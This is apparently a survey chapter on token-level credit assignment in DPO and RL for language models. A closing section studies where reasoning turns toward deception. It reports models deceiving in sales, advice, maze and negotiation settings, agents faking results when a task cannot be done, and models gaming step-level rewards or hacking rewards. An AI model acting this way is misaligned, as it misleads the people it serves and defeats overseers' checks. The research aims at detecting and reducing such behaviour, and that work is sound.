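This avoids cDPO's difficulty with unusual words, since a token that both models find equally likely gets a weight of 1 whatever its probability. With perfect models, "negative" would get a weight of 4.5 in a preferred response and "(a" a weight of 0.6. Ordinary DPO pushes "(a" up about a quarter harder than "negative", but with these weights the push on "negative" would be almost six times as strong as the push on "(a". Training would still raise "(a", because the weights can shrink a push but can't reverse it.

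Liu and colleagues tested TIS-DPO on safety and summarization instead of mathematics. For safety, they trained Llama-2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about harmful requests, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. They built the contrasting models in three ways.

| Training | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO with equal weights | 74.9% |
| TIS-DPO, one model with "harmless" and "harmful" prompts | 75.9% |
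| TIS-DPO, models fine-tuned on preferred or rejected responses | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, models trained with DPO on normal or swapped pairs | 96.7% |

The comparison with equal weights, a kind of control that cDPO lacks, suggests that the estimated weights produced nearly all of the gain. Helpfulness scores hardly changed. Random weights cut the safe share to 21%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as random numbers between the two clipping limits, so about a quarter would be negative and would train the model in the wrong direction.

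In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) select tokens instead of weighting them. Their method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with ordinary DPO and scores each token by how much that training raised or lowered its log-probability. A larger model then trains on only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. The 2025 conference version reports up to 60% less GPU time.

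In theory, a perfect oracle's score equals the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward, so it is closely related to Δ. But the oracle had only about a billion parameters, while the models trained on its choices had up to 13 billion. Since success probabilities depend on the model, a token that is decisive for the oracle may not matter for the larger model.

SePO had the best win rate for all five models on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. It did less well on mathematics and code, winning only 40% of those comparisons on another benchmark, MT-Bench. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn. This is plausible, though MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories. The quality of the oracle clearly matters. When the oracle was trained on less than 40% of the data, a 1.1-billion-parameter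 model trained on the tokens it selected ended up worse than before training.

### Confidence and gradients

Other methods score tokens without training extra models. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens whose current probability is at or below the average for that response. This adds no computation, because training calculates those probabilities anyway. The method keeps about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end.

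They added this rule to DPO and to SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model and averages over response length. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 25.4% |
| DPO on low-confidence tokens | 23.3% | 29.4% |
| SimPO | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| SimPO on low-confidence tokens | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| SimPO on random tokens, same share | 23.3% | 24.0% |

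The random control shows that the choice of tokens matters, not just their number. Yoon and colleagues justify choosing low-confidence tokens by showing that these have larger gradients. But a large gradient does not show that a token affected the outcome, and the same imbalance in gradients makes whole-response DPO update "(a" too strongly.

A better reason for leaving out near-certain tokens is that they can hardly change the success probability. But confidence is not enough to identify the pivotal tokens among the rest, since most of the improbable tokens in the cubic-equation example had no sharp effect.

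TI-DPO, proposed by Yang, Lin and colleagues, uses gradients differently. It takes the model's most confident prediction for the last token of a response and measures how sensitive that prediction is to each earlier token. These sensitivities make up 70% of the weight. The other 30% comes from a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, which is meant to offset models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text. TI-DPO also adds a second loss that pulls newly generated text towards the preferred response.

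A token's influence on the last token does not necessarily reflect its influence on whether the answer is right. For example, a number copied into the conclusion could score highly even though the decisive choice came much earlier. The bell curve depends only on a token's position. When Yang, Lin and colleagues used the curve alone, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8%, compared with 81.0% for the usual mixture of curve and gradients, so the gradients added only about one percentage point.

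TI-DPO's reported average across six benchmarks is 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. However, the paper's separate results for each model give TI-DPO an average of 61.9, which eliminates its narrow lead over GRPO but not its gain over DPO.

### Short solutions built around shared steps

Another method rewrites the preferred response to contain less irrelevant text. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* that all correct solutions to a problem pass through the same few essential facts or steps, which they call decision pivots. They sample several solutions and keep the correct ones. A fine-tuned copy of the model then merges these into one short solution, which must still lead the model to the right answer. They train the model using ordinary DPO, with the short solution as preferred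 and the original correct solutions as rejected.

A decision pivot is nearly the opposite of a pivotal token. Every correct solution must include the decision pivot, whereas a pivotal token is often only one of several valid options and happens to suit the model.

Cho and colleagues report gains on logic, medical and mathematics questions, mainly with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They argue that DPO raises probabilities precisely at the pivots, because those are the main places where the short solution differs from the others. This is doubtful, since a merged and shortened solution will usually differ in wording almost from the start, and DPO then adjusts the probability of every later token. DPO also lowers the probability of solutions that were correct, so some of the effect may come from teaching the model to be brief.

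### Checking the scores against rollouts

None of the main experiments on these methods compares the token scores with rollouts. This is surprising for cDPO, because Lin and colleagues had already used rollouts to find critical tokens in nearly 200 wrong solutions and could have looked up those tokens' contrastive scores. Liu and colleagues displayed the TIS-DPO weights on sample answers, where words about safety or danger tended to have high weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues judged SePO's scores by the performance of the models trained using them, and Yoon and colleagues compared ConfPO's confidence values with gradient sizes. Cho and colleagues checked only that a whole short solution leads to the right answer, not whether any single step changes the probability of success.

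For TI-DPO, Yang, Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from each benchmark and correlated the average of the five highest token weights with whether the answer was right. The correlations were weak, ranging from 0.18 to 0.35. They were also measured across questions, so they don't show which tokens within an answer determined whether it was right.

Shi and colleagues directly checked the candidate tokens they had found by rewording questions. They took 100 wrong solutions to MATH problems and, in each of ten runs, randomly sampled 40% of the candidates. They ran rollouts from the points where those tokens appeared, from positions 5 to 10 tokens later, and from random positions for comparison. The same test would work for any of the scores above and would take only a small fraction of the rollouts needed to label a whole training set.

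## Token-level credit in reinforcement learning

The preference methods described so far train on a fixed set of paired responses. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and each update makes the tokens of successful responses more likely and those of failed ones less likely. Developers train reasoning models this way on questions whose answers a program can check. Success probabilities change with every update, so measurements of which tokens matter soon go out of date. A useful credit signal must therefore take little enough compute to recalculate throughout training. The experiments so far cover mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers, but not deception.

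### Equal credit for every token

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* responses to one question, and each gets a reward *R* of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

This number is the response's advantage. Leaving aside limits on how far one batch can move the model, the update from response *i* follows

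$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

so every token in the response has the same advantage. If four of eight responses are right, each token in those four gets +1 and each token in the other four gets −1. If only one is right, its tokens get about +2.6 and all the others about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal.

### Credit as a change in success probability

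The only reward here is 1 for a right answer, so the value of a prefix, meaning the reward to expect from it, is its success probability. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it:

$$A_t = p_t - p_{t-1} = \Delta_t.$$

This is the same Δ that defines a pivotal token. Over a response, these changes add up to *R* − *p*₀, the final reward minus the success probability from the prompt alone. Token-level credit divides that amount among the tokens, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation and gives the full result to every token.

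In an invented example, a model gives eight responses to a problem, and four are right. Two of the eight share their first three steps and differ only in the fourth.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4, right answer | Step 4, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success probability after | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit from the change in value | 0 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
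| GRPO credit in the right response | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | |
| GRPO credit in the wrong response | −1 | −1 | −1 | | −1 |

GRPO rewards the harmful step 3 in the right response and penalises the helpful step 2 in the wrong one. As in whole-response DPO, these errors cancel out over enough samples. After step 3, the model succeeds 60% of the time, so GRPO gives that step an average credit of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The average credit over everything the model might have written in its place is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Step 3 therefore differs from that average by −0.6, which is the −0.30 in the table divided by the standard deviation of 0.5.

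Giving every token in a response the same credit is right on average but noisy. Separately sampled responses seldom share a long prefix, so a step has to be compared with its alternatives across many loosely similar responses.

### VinePPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested those predictions against averages of 256 rollouts, using a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. The value network came within 0.05 of the rollout average at most about 65% of the time. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. This may explain why GRPO works well without a value network.

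VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. The current model writes nine continuations from the end of each reasoning step, and the fraction that succeed is the estimated value of the prefix up to that point. Every token in a step receives the same credit, which is the change in value from the start of the step to its end. The model does not train on the extra continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the idea from the "vine" variant of a 2015 algorithm, which had to return to an earlier state of its environment. This is impossible in many settings, but with text it only requires feeding the prefix back into the model.

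By the same test, estimates from nine rollouts were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Most of those accurate estimates must be for prefixes from which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. This fits the paper's finding that most steps barely change the success probability.

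When the success rate is near 0.5, the difference between two nine-rollout estimates has a standard error of 0.24, which is too large to tell whether a particular step was pivotal. Training still works despite this noise because the errors average out over thousands of updates. Even one rollout per step worked reasonably well, although three did better and nine better still.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with the larger gap on the harder MATH problems. Each update took up to five times as long as in PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment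 helps. However, the solutions were short by current standards, and the compute needed for rollouts from every step grows much faster than the length of the response.

Zhang also cautions that feeding a prefix back in does not exactly restore the model's internal state at that point, which can add noise. Repeating identical branches would measure this noise.

### Resetting to an earlier step

A cheaper option is to run rollouts from only one point in a failed response and train on them as well. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, propose two such methods. Both spend eight rollouts on each question:

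1. Sample responses from the prompt until one is wrong, and set that one aside.
2. Collect four other responses from the prompt as an ordinary GRPO group.
3. Choose a step in the wrong response and cut the text just before it.
4. Sample four new continuations from there as a second group.
5. Compute advantages within each group, and in the second group train only on the new text.

Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses the step at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model reads its own numbered steps and names the first wrong one.

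In the example above, a reset after step 2 would produce a group with an average reward of about 0.9. Continuations that begin with the harmful third step succeed 60% of the time, so their credit would average 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 before scaling, which is the correct credit for that step. The later steps in each continuation would still all get the same credit. The reset point also has to be well chosen, because with a success probability of 0.9, all four continuations would be correct about two thirds of the time and provide no training signal.

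Samanta and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm would benefit from an oracle that identifies the prefixes with room for a clearly better next step. If only a tenth of prefixes are of this kind, the oracle would cut the samples needed for an update by a factor of 100 and raise the guaranteed improvement fivefold. The proof assumes that the oracle is never wrong.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo, while RRPO scored about the same as GRPO overall. The table shows four of the Qwen results, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

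| Training | Olympiad problems | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 26.9 ± 6.8 |
| RRPO | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 39.8 ± 13.0 |
| SRPO | 25.5 ± 1.2 | 74.9 ± 0.2 | 80.6 ± 0.9 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

None of these methods beat the untrained model on the kind of problem used in training. The large gains were on science and common-sense questions, and some varied widely between runs. Better credit for mathematical steps seems an unlikely explanation for a 19-point gain in physics after training on 400 olympiad problems. Some of that gain may come from a simpler change, such as fewer badly formatted answers.

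The coding results are clearer. On 383 LiveCodeBench problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster and ended with a higher pass rate. Training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so the results show how fast the model learned those problems, not how well it handles new ones.

Samanta and colleagues also checked how well OLMo located its coding errors, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. In responses of about 17 steps, roughly half of the resets fell at or before the step where the judge placed the error, leaving an error-free prefix. This standard is lenient, because a reset to the first step would always pass. At least one of the four continuations solved the problem in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was error-free and 16.3% when it contained the error. Some of this gap may arise because earlier resets leave more of the solution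 to rewrite.

The first wrong step is also not always the best place to reset. Lin and colleagues showed in their work on critical tokens that an earlier choice can already have made the error likely. A reset just before the error would keep that choice.

### Training only on high-entropy tokens

Measuring a model's uncertainty about the next token takes almost no compute. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this uncertainty to decide which tokens to train on. They calculated the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every position, kept the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each batch, and ignored the rest. The tokens they kept still received uniform credit. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips questions whose responses are all right or all wrong.

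| Base model | Tokens trained | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 |

The method did not harm the smallest model and improved the larger two. The largest gain, 11 points, amounts to about three questions, because the AIME has only 30 questions a year. Training on the other 80% of tokens made the 8B model much worse than training on all of them.

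Most tokens can be left out, which is less surprising given how predictable many of them are. In a sample of a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what to write. These tokens can hardly affect the outcome, and their gradients are close to zero. Only the other discarded tokens, about 30% of the total, could have made much difference.

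Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains come from exploration. Models trained on the top 20% of tokens stayed more uncertain overall and wrote longer responses, with the 32B model averaging about 12,200 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of 9,600. If this is right, the method does not work by identifying which tokens led to success.

Entropy measures how the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, not whether those tokens lead to different outcomes. A model might give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities and succeed equally often after either. A token can also be pivotal where entropy is low. In Abdin and colleagues' cubic-equation example, the harmful token "(a" had a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for the alternative. That gives an entropy of 0.37, well below the 0.67 cut-off for the top 20% of tokens for Qwen3-8B. The entropy at the helpful token, "negative", was at least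 0.74. Training only on tokens above that cut-off would therefore include "negative" and skip "(a", although both are pivotal.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first word of a response, usually an opener such as "First" or "Let". For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the most likely opener had an average probability of 65% and the 20th most likely about 0.001%. Accuracy was similar when the model was forced to start with the most likely opener (87.7%) or the 20th (85.4%), although different openers led to noticeably different solutions. GRPO credits every token in a response equally, so training makes the most likely opener even more dominant simply because it appears in most of the successful responses.

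Kim and No instead spread the rollouts evenly over several likely openers. This raised the same model's average across four harder mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 to 43.8. By leaving the first token out of the loss, they showed that the gain came from the wider variety of solutions, not from more accurate credit for the opener. Varying a token in training can therefore help even if the choice of token has almost no effect on the success rate.

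In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe entropy as only loosely correlated with a token's contribution. They instead use the gradients of a process reward model, a network trained to score reasoning steps, to estimate how much each token affected the score. Adding this signal to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 28.8 to 40.3. Plain GRPO had no process reward model, so the gain combines the benefit of scoring steps with that of dividing the scores among tokens.

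### Masking parts of the reasoning

Another way to estimate a token's importance without rollouts is to hide part of the reasoning and see whether the model can still give its answer. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replaced up to ten spans in each response with padding, one at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the final answer fell. The spans were mostly calculations and sentences. Those whose replacement caused larger falls got more weight in DAPO, on a scale from 0.5 to 4. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three runs.

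| Weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured importance | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Equal | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Inverted importance | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The gains over equal weights are 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training. Inverting the weights as a control gave the lowest accuracy for all three models, which makes the result more convincing than the size of the gains suggests. Chains of calculations appeared in 28% of the most important spans but only 2.5% of the least important ones. The extra passes lengthened training by 32% to 74%. The method gave no consistent benefit on code, perhaps because the search patterns were written for arithmetic and a program has no single final answer to test.

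Masking measures how much the stated answer depends on a span, whether or not that answer is right. Most of the spans that Khandoga and colleagues analysed came from wrong responses, and these had slightly higher average importance than spans from correct ones. Repetition can also affect a span's score. In one example, the line that calculated the final answer, 28, had the lowest score in the solution, probably because the next line repeated the number.

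### Likelihood shifts under opposing hints

Several recent methods give the model a hint, such as the correct answer, and measure how this changes the probability of each token it has already written. They treat tokens that become more likely as good ones. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested this assumption with two opposite hints. One described the solution as correct and brilliant, and the other described it as wrong and terrible. If the changes in probability showed which tokens were good, they should mostly have reversed between the two hints.

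Across 400 responses, about 8% to 10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both hints, and 91% to 96% of those moved in the same direction both times. The largest shifts were at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and operators hardly moved. Much of the change therefore seems to be a reaction to having a hint at all.

He and colleagues trained on the direction of the shifts by letting their sign override GRPO's credit for the tokens that shifted most. This reversed the credit of only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words like "the" and "but".

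Slightly reducing the credit of the tokens that shifted most, regardless of direction, did work. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, this scored 4.7 points higher than GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Stronger reductions made training collapse.

He and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues', because many of the words that He and colleagues trained on less are high-entropy connecting words. But a mild increase in these words' credit also beat GRPO, so it is unclear from the experiments whether they should get more credit or less. He and colleagues describe them as interchangeable surface forms. They often are, but in Ko and colleagues' AIME example, "But wait" led the model to check its arithmetic and recover.

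Despite this finding, comparing the two hints could still reveal a signal, because any shared reaction cancels out. Lin and colleagues' contrastive weights rely on a similar comparison. He and colleagues tested a baseline that contrasts correct and incorrect responses in this way, but it beat GRPO by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average.

### When correct steps become the goal

Credit can also come from a judge that checks each step for mistakes. In *CAPO* (2025), Xie, Shi and colleagues had a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters list the wrong steps in each response. The reward for a token was then

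$$R_t = C \cdot [\text{answer is right}] - P \cdot [\text{token is in a wrong step}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With *C* = 2 and *P* = 1, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four mathematics benchmarks was 34.8, compared with 31.2 for GRPO. Using a judge to grade only the final answer gave no gain, so the judgments of individual steps seem to have made the difference.

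When the penalty for wrong steps was too large, the model learned to write long strings of simple, correct steps. Its average reward per token rose while its accuracy on final answers fell. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising *P* from 1 to 5 lowered the score on OlympiadBench from 19.1 to 15.1 and on the AMC 2023 competition from 23.9 to 16.6.

For example, suppose half of the responses are right and the judge flags 30% of the tokens in both right and wrong responses. With *P* = 1, the average reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A correct step in a wrong response gets a below-average reward of 0, so training makes it less likely. With *P* = 5, the average falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the same step is above average. The model can then gain by adding easy steps that never lead to an answer.

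Credit based on changes in success probability does not have this weakness if the estimates are accurate. A correct but pointless step doesn't change the success probability, so it gets no credit, and the credits in a response add up to *R* − *p*₀ however many steps it contains.

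## Locating the point where reasoning turns toward deception or harm

Rollouts can locate a turn toward deception in the same way as a turn toward a wrong answer, with two changes to the method. The outcome judge has to detect deception, so it cannot rely on an answer key. The unit is usually a sentence rather than a token, because a sentence is long enough to express a decision. Almost all the evidence here is about locating the turns rather than training a model on them.

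Judging whether an output is deceptive is the harder part. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines an output as deceptive if it conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model and a listener's belief in it would help the model carry out its instructions. Neither condition is easy to check from the finished text alone. Merrill and Srivastava therefore built settings in which a program holds all the facts and labels each action by a fixed rule.

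### Five settings in which deception pays

| Setting | What only the model knows | Its stated goal | Action labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own hand | Get rid of all its cards first | Playing a face-down card that does not match the claimed rank |
| Maze guide | The full maze and the shortest directions | Keep the explorer in the maze longer, to earn more | Recommending a direction that is not on a shortest path |
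| Investment adviser | Returns, volatility and commissions | Earn the most commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest volatility |
| Used-car seller | A list of the car's defects | Sell at the current price | Choosing to conceal the defect the buyer asks about |
| Job candidate | Which other offers it holds | Get the most pay | Claiming a higher offer that does not exist |

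The prompts contain no instruction to deceive, but each gives the model a goal that deception would serve. In some settings, the other party can counter deception. The card player and the explorer can challenge a move, and the investor can pay for a second opinion, in which case the adviser loses its commission.

Merrill and Srivastava tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They sampled several responses to the same prompt and kept one honest and one deceptive response, so the situation cannot explain why one ended in deception. They collected about 2,500 responses of each kind for every model and setting, or 100,000 in all. The work took six weeks on about 24 GPUs.

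### A two-stage search

The deception rate after a sentence is the fraction of 50 continuations from that point that end in a deceptive action. Merrill and Srivastava did not measure it after every sentence. For a deceptive trace, the search has two stages:

1. Use binary search to find the earliest sentence after which the deception rate exceeds 0.5.
2. Among the positions tested so far, find the neighbouring pair with the largest rise between them and test the position halfway. Do this eight times.

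A trace has 43 to 70 sentences on average, depending on the model, and the search tests 14 or 15 of them. Unlike the search for pivotal tokens in mathematics, this search continues even when the deception rate is similar at both ends of a segment.

A sentence is a deceptive commitment juncture if it raises the deception rate by more than 0.3, and an honest one if it lowers the rate by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference between two estimates is at most about 0.10, so the threshold is at least three standard errors. Over 14 comparisons, noise would produce a false juncture in at most one or two traces in a hundred. But a true rise of 0.2 would still exceed the threshold about one time in seven when the deception rate is near 0.5. Merrill and Srivastava found many more changes between 0.1 and 0.2 than above 0.3, so some junctures are probably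 smaller changes that noise pushed over the threshold.

They also checked whether 50 continuations were enough. For 100 short traces from Bluff, they ran 100 continuations after every sentence and compared random subsets of 50 with the full set. When the full set showed a jump of at least 0.3, the subsets showed it within one sentence of the same position 94.4% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 100 continuations they were compared with. The check also tested every sentence, so it does not measure how many turns the two-stage search misses.

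### How often a trace has a juncture

The table gives the share of traces that contain a juncture toward their eventual outcome and the average position of the first such juncture. A position of 50% is halfway through the trace.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Position | Honest traces with a juncture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
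| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B has the fewest junctures toward deception and the most toward honesty. Its starting rate of deception may explain this pattern better than a gradual drift into deception would. If a model would deceive 90% of the time in some situation, the rate can rise by only 10 percentage points over a deceptive trace, which is too little for a juncture unless the rate falls first. Over an honest trace from the same prompt, the rate has to fall by 90 points.

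The results for separate settings fit this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B played the investment adviser, 2.2% of its deceptive traces had a juncture, compared with 78.6% of its honest ones, which is expected if it recommended the bad product by default. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B played the maze guide, 81.8% of its deceptive traces and 1.6% of its honest ones had a juncture, which suggests that it was honest by default. If a model deceives by default, training may have no turn toward deception to penalise, but it can often reward a sharp turn toward honesty.

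Junctures tend to come fairly late. Merrill and Srivastava point out that repairs could therefore take little compute, since one could keep the text before the juncture and regenerate only what follows. But the position varies widely across models and tasks. Deceptive junctures came 47.5% of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B selling cars and 80.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B negotiating a job offer.

Reasoning can also turn late in ordinary problem solving. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks a model's confidence in its final answer on such problems and finds that a single sentence usually settles the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, that sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, a range that includes the 57.3% for that model's deceptive junctures. In a Gemma model, it came 13% to 23% of the way through. When a model turns toward deception may therefore depend largely on how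 early it tends to make decisions in general.

### Traces without a juncture

Depending on the model, between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces had no detected juncture, and the share was more than half for three of the four models. Some of these traces probably began with a high deception rate. In others, the rate may have risen in smaller steps, since four rises of 0.2 can take it from 0.2 to 1 without a juncture. In still others, the outcome may have stayed uncertain until the model chose its action, after the last sentence of reasoning.

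The search must also have missed some turns, because it tested only a fifth to a third of the sentences. It is most likely to miss temporary turns, because a later fall can hide an earlier rise, as in the token-level search. A large, lasting rise is harder to miss because the search keeps halving the gap with the largest rise, but a long gradual rise elsewhere in the trace can use up the eight refinements. The published shares are therefore too low, though missed turns probably don't account for most of the traces without a juncture. Training only at junctures would leave many deceptive traces untouched.

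Measurements inside a model also suggest that deception can build up over time. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent could report the problem or fake a result. They trained detectors on the network's hidden states from before the first openly honest or deceptive step. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive run above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

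The detector scored 0.89 using every earlier step and 0.90 when it ignored the last seven. When Li and colleagues instead applied their detectors from the start of each run, the average score rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because the detectors were trained on longer stretches and the first steps may have differed from that training data. The agent always picked the most likely token, so honest and deceptive runs must mostly have come from different tasks. The detectors may therefore partly be detecting tasks on which the agent tends to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava's pairs from identical prompts avoid that problem.

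The timing also varies between models for other kinds of misconduct. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), the internal signal of reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) rose late in Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning. In Falcon3-7B, the signal became more even across the reasoning as the share of reward-hacking examples in the model's training data grew.

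### Deception or error?

A maze guide that recommends a longer route may be confused rather than deceptive, and an adviser that picks a bad product may have misread the table. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A judge that looks only at the result would find deceit a quarter of the time, although the program has no goal of deceiving anyone.

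The prompts make ignorance an unlikely explanation for bad advice. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions and adds that all others lead to longer paths. The adviser sees every product's figures side by side. In one example, the bad product pays the adviser $3,500 and has an expected return of 0.15%, while a much safer one returns 0.20% and pays no commission. Still, small models misread their prompts, and Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that the maze label conflates a poor move with deceptive intent. One way to separate the two would be to run the same mazes with a guide that earns more when the explorer leaves quickly, because any longer routes it still recommended would be errors.

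The adviser and seller labels have a different weakness, because they don't depend on what the message says. An adviser that recommended the bad product while openly stating its risk and commission would be labeled deceptive. A seller that chose to disclose a defect but then played it down in its reply would be labeled honest.

These doubts hardly change the estimates of how common junctures are. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranges from 16.0% to 58.2% across the models with the maze included, and from 15.7% to 52.3% without it. In Bluff, where the label is most secure because a card either matches the claim or does not, the range is 26.1% to 44.4%. The doubts matter more for training. If a juncture in the maze is the point where the model misread its prompt, penalising that juncture would teach the model to read more carefully, not to be more honest.

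### What human readers see at a juncture

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether people recognise the junctures. In one task, crowdworkers read part of a deceptive trace and predicted what the model would do. When the text stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. The share predicted as deceptive rose to 78.7% when the text included the juncture.

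In the other task, workers read the whole passage and marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In 34.2% of responses, workers said no sentence made it clear. Among the rest, the majority choice matched the detected juncture 96.8% of the time. Individual workers agreed less often, from 63.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

This is good evidence that many junctures are sentences in which the model states a decision, not statistical accidents. However, each task used only 100 examples, and the high agreement excludes cases that readers found unclear. A human reviewer could probably confirm many proposed junctures but would struggle with the ambiguous ones.

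### Predicting junctures without rollouts

A detector that recognised junctures as they formed would save most of the rollouts. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth, using three kinds of input:

- **Words:** how often words and word pairs occur in the latest sentence or in the whole prefix.
- **Activations:** the final layer's hidden state at the end of the sentence.
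- **Attention:** how strongly the model draws on the current sentence compared with earlier text, how concentrated that attention is, and how sharply both change from one sentence to the next.

| Input | AUROC for deceptive junctures, range over the four models |
|---|---|
| Words, latest sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| Activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.701–0.755 |

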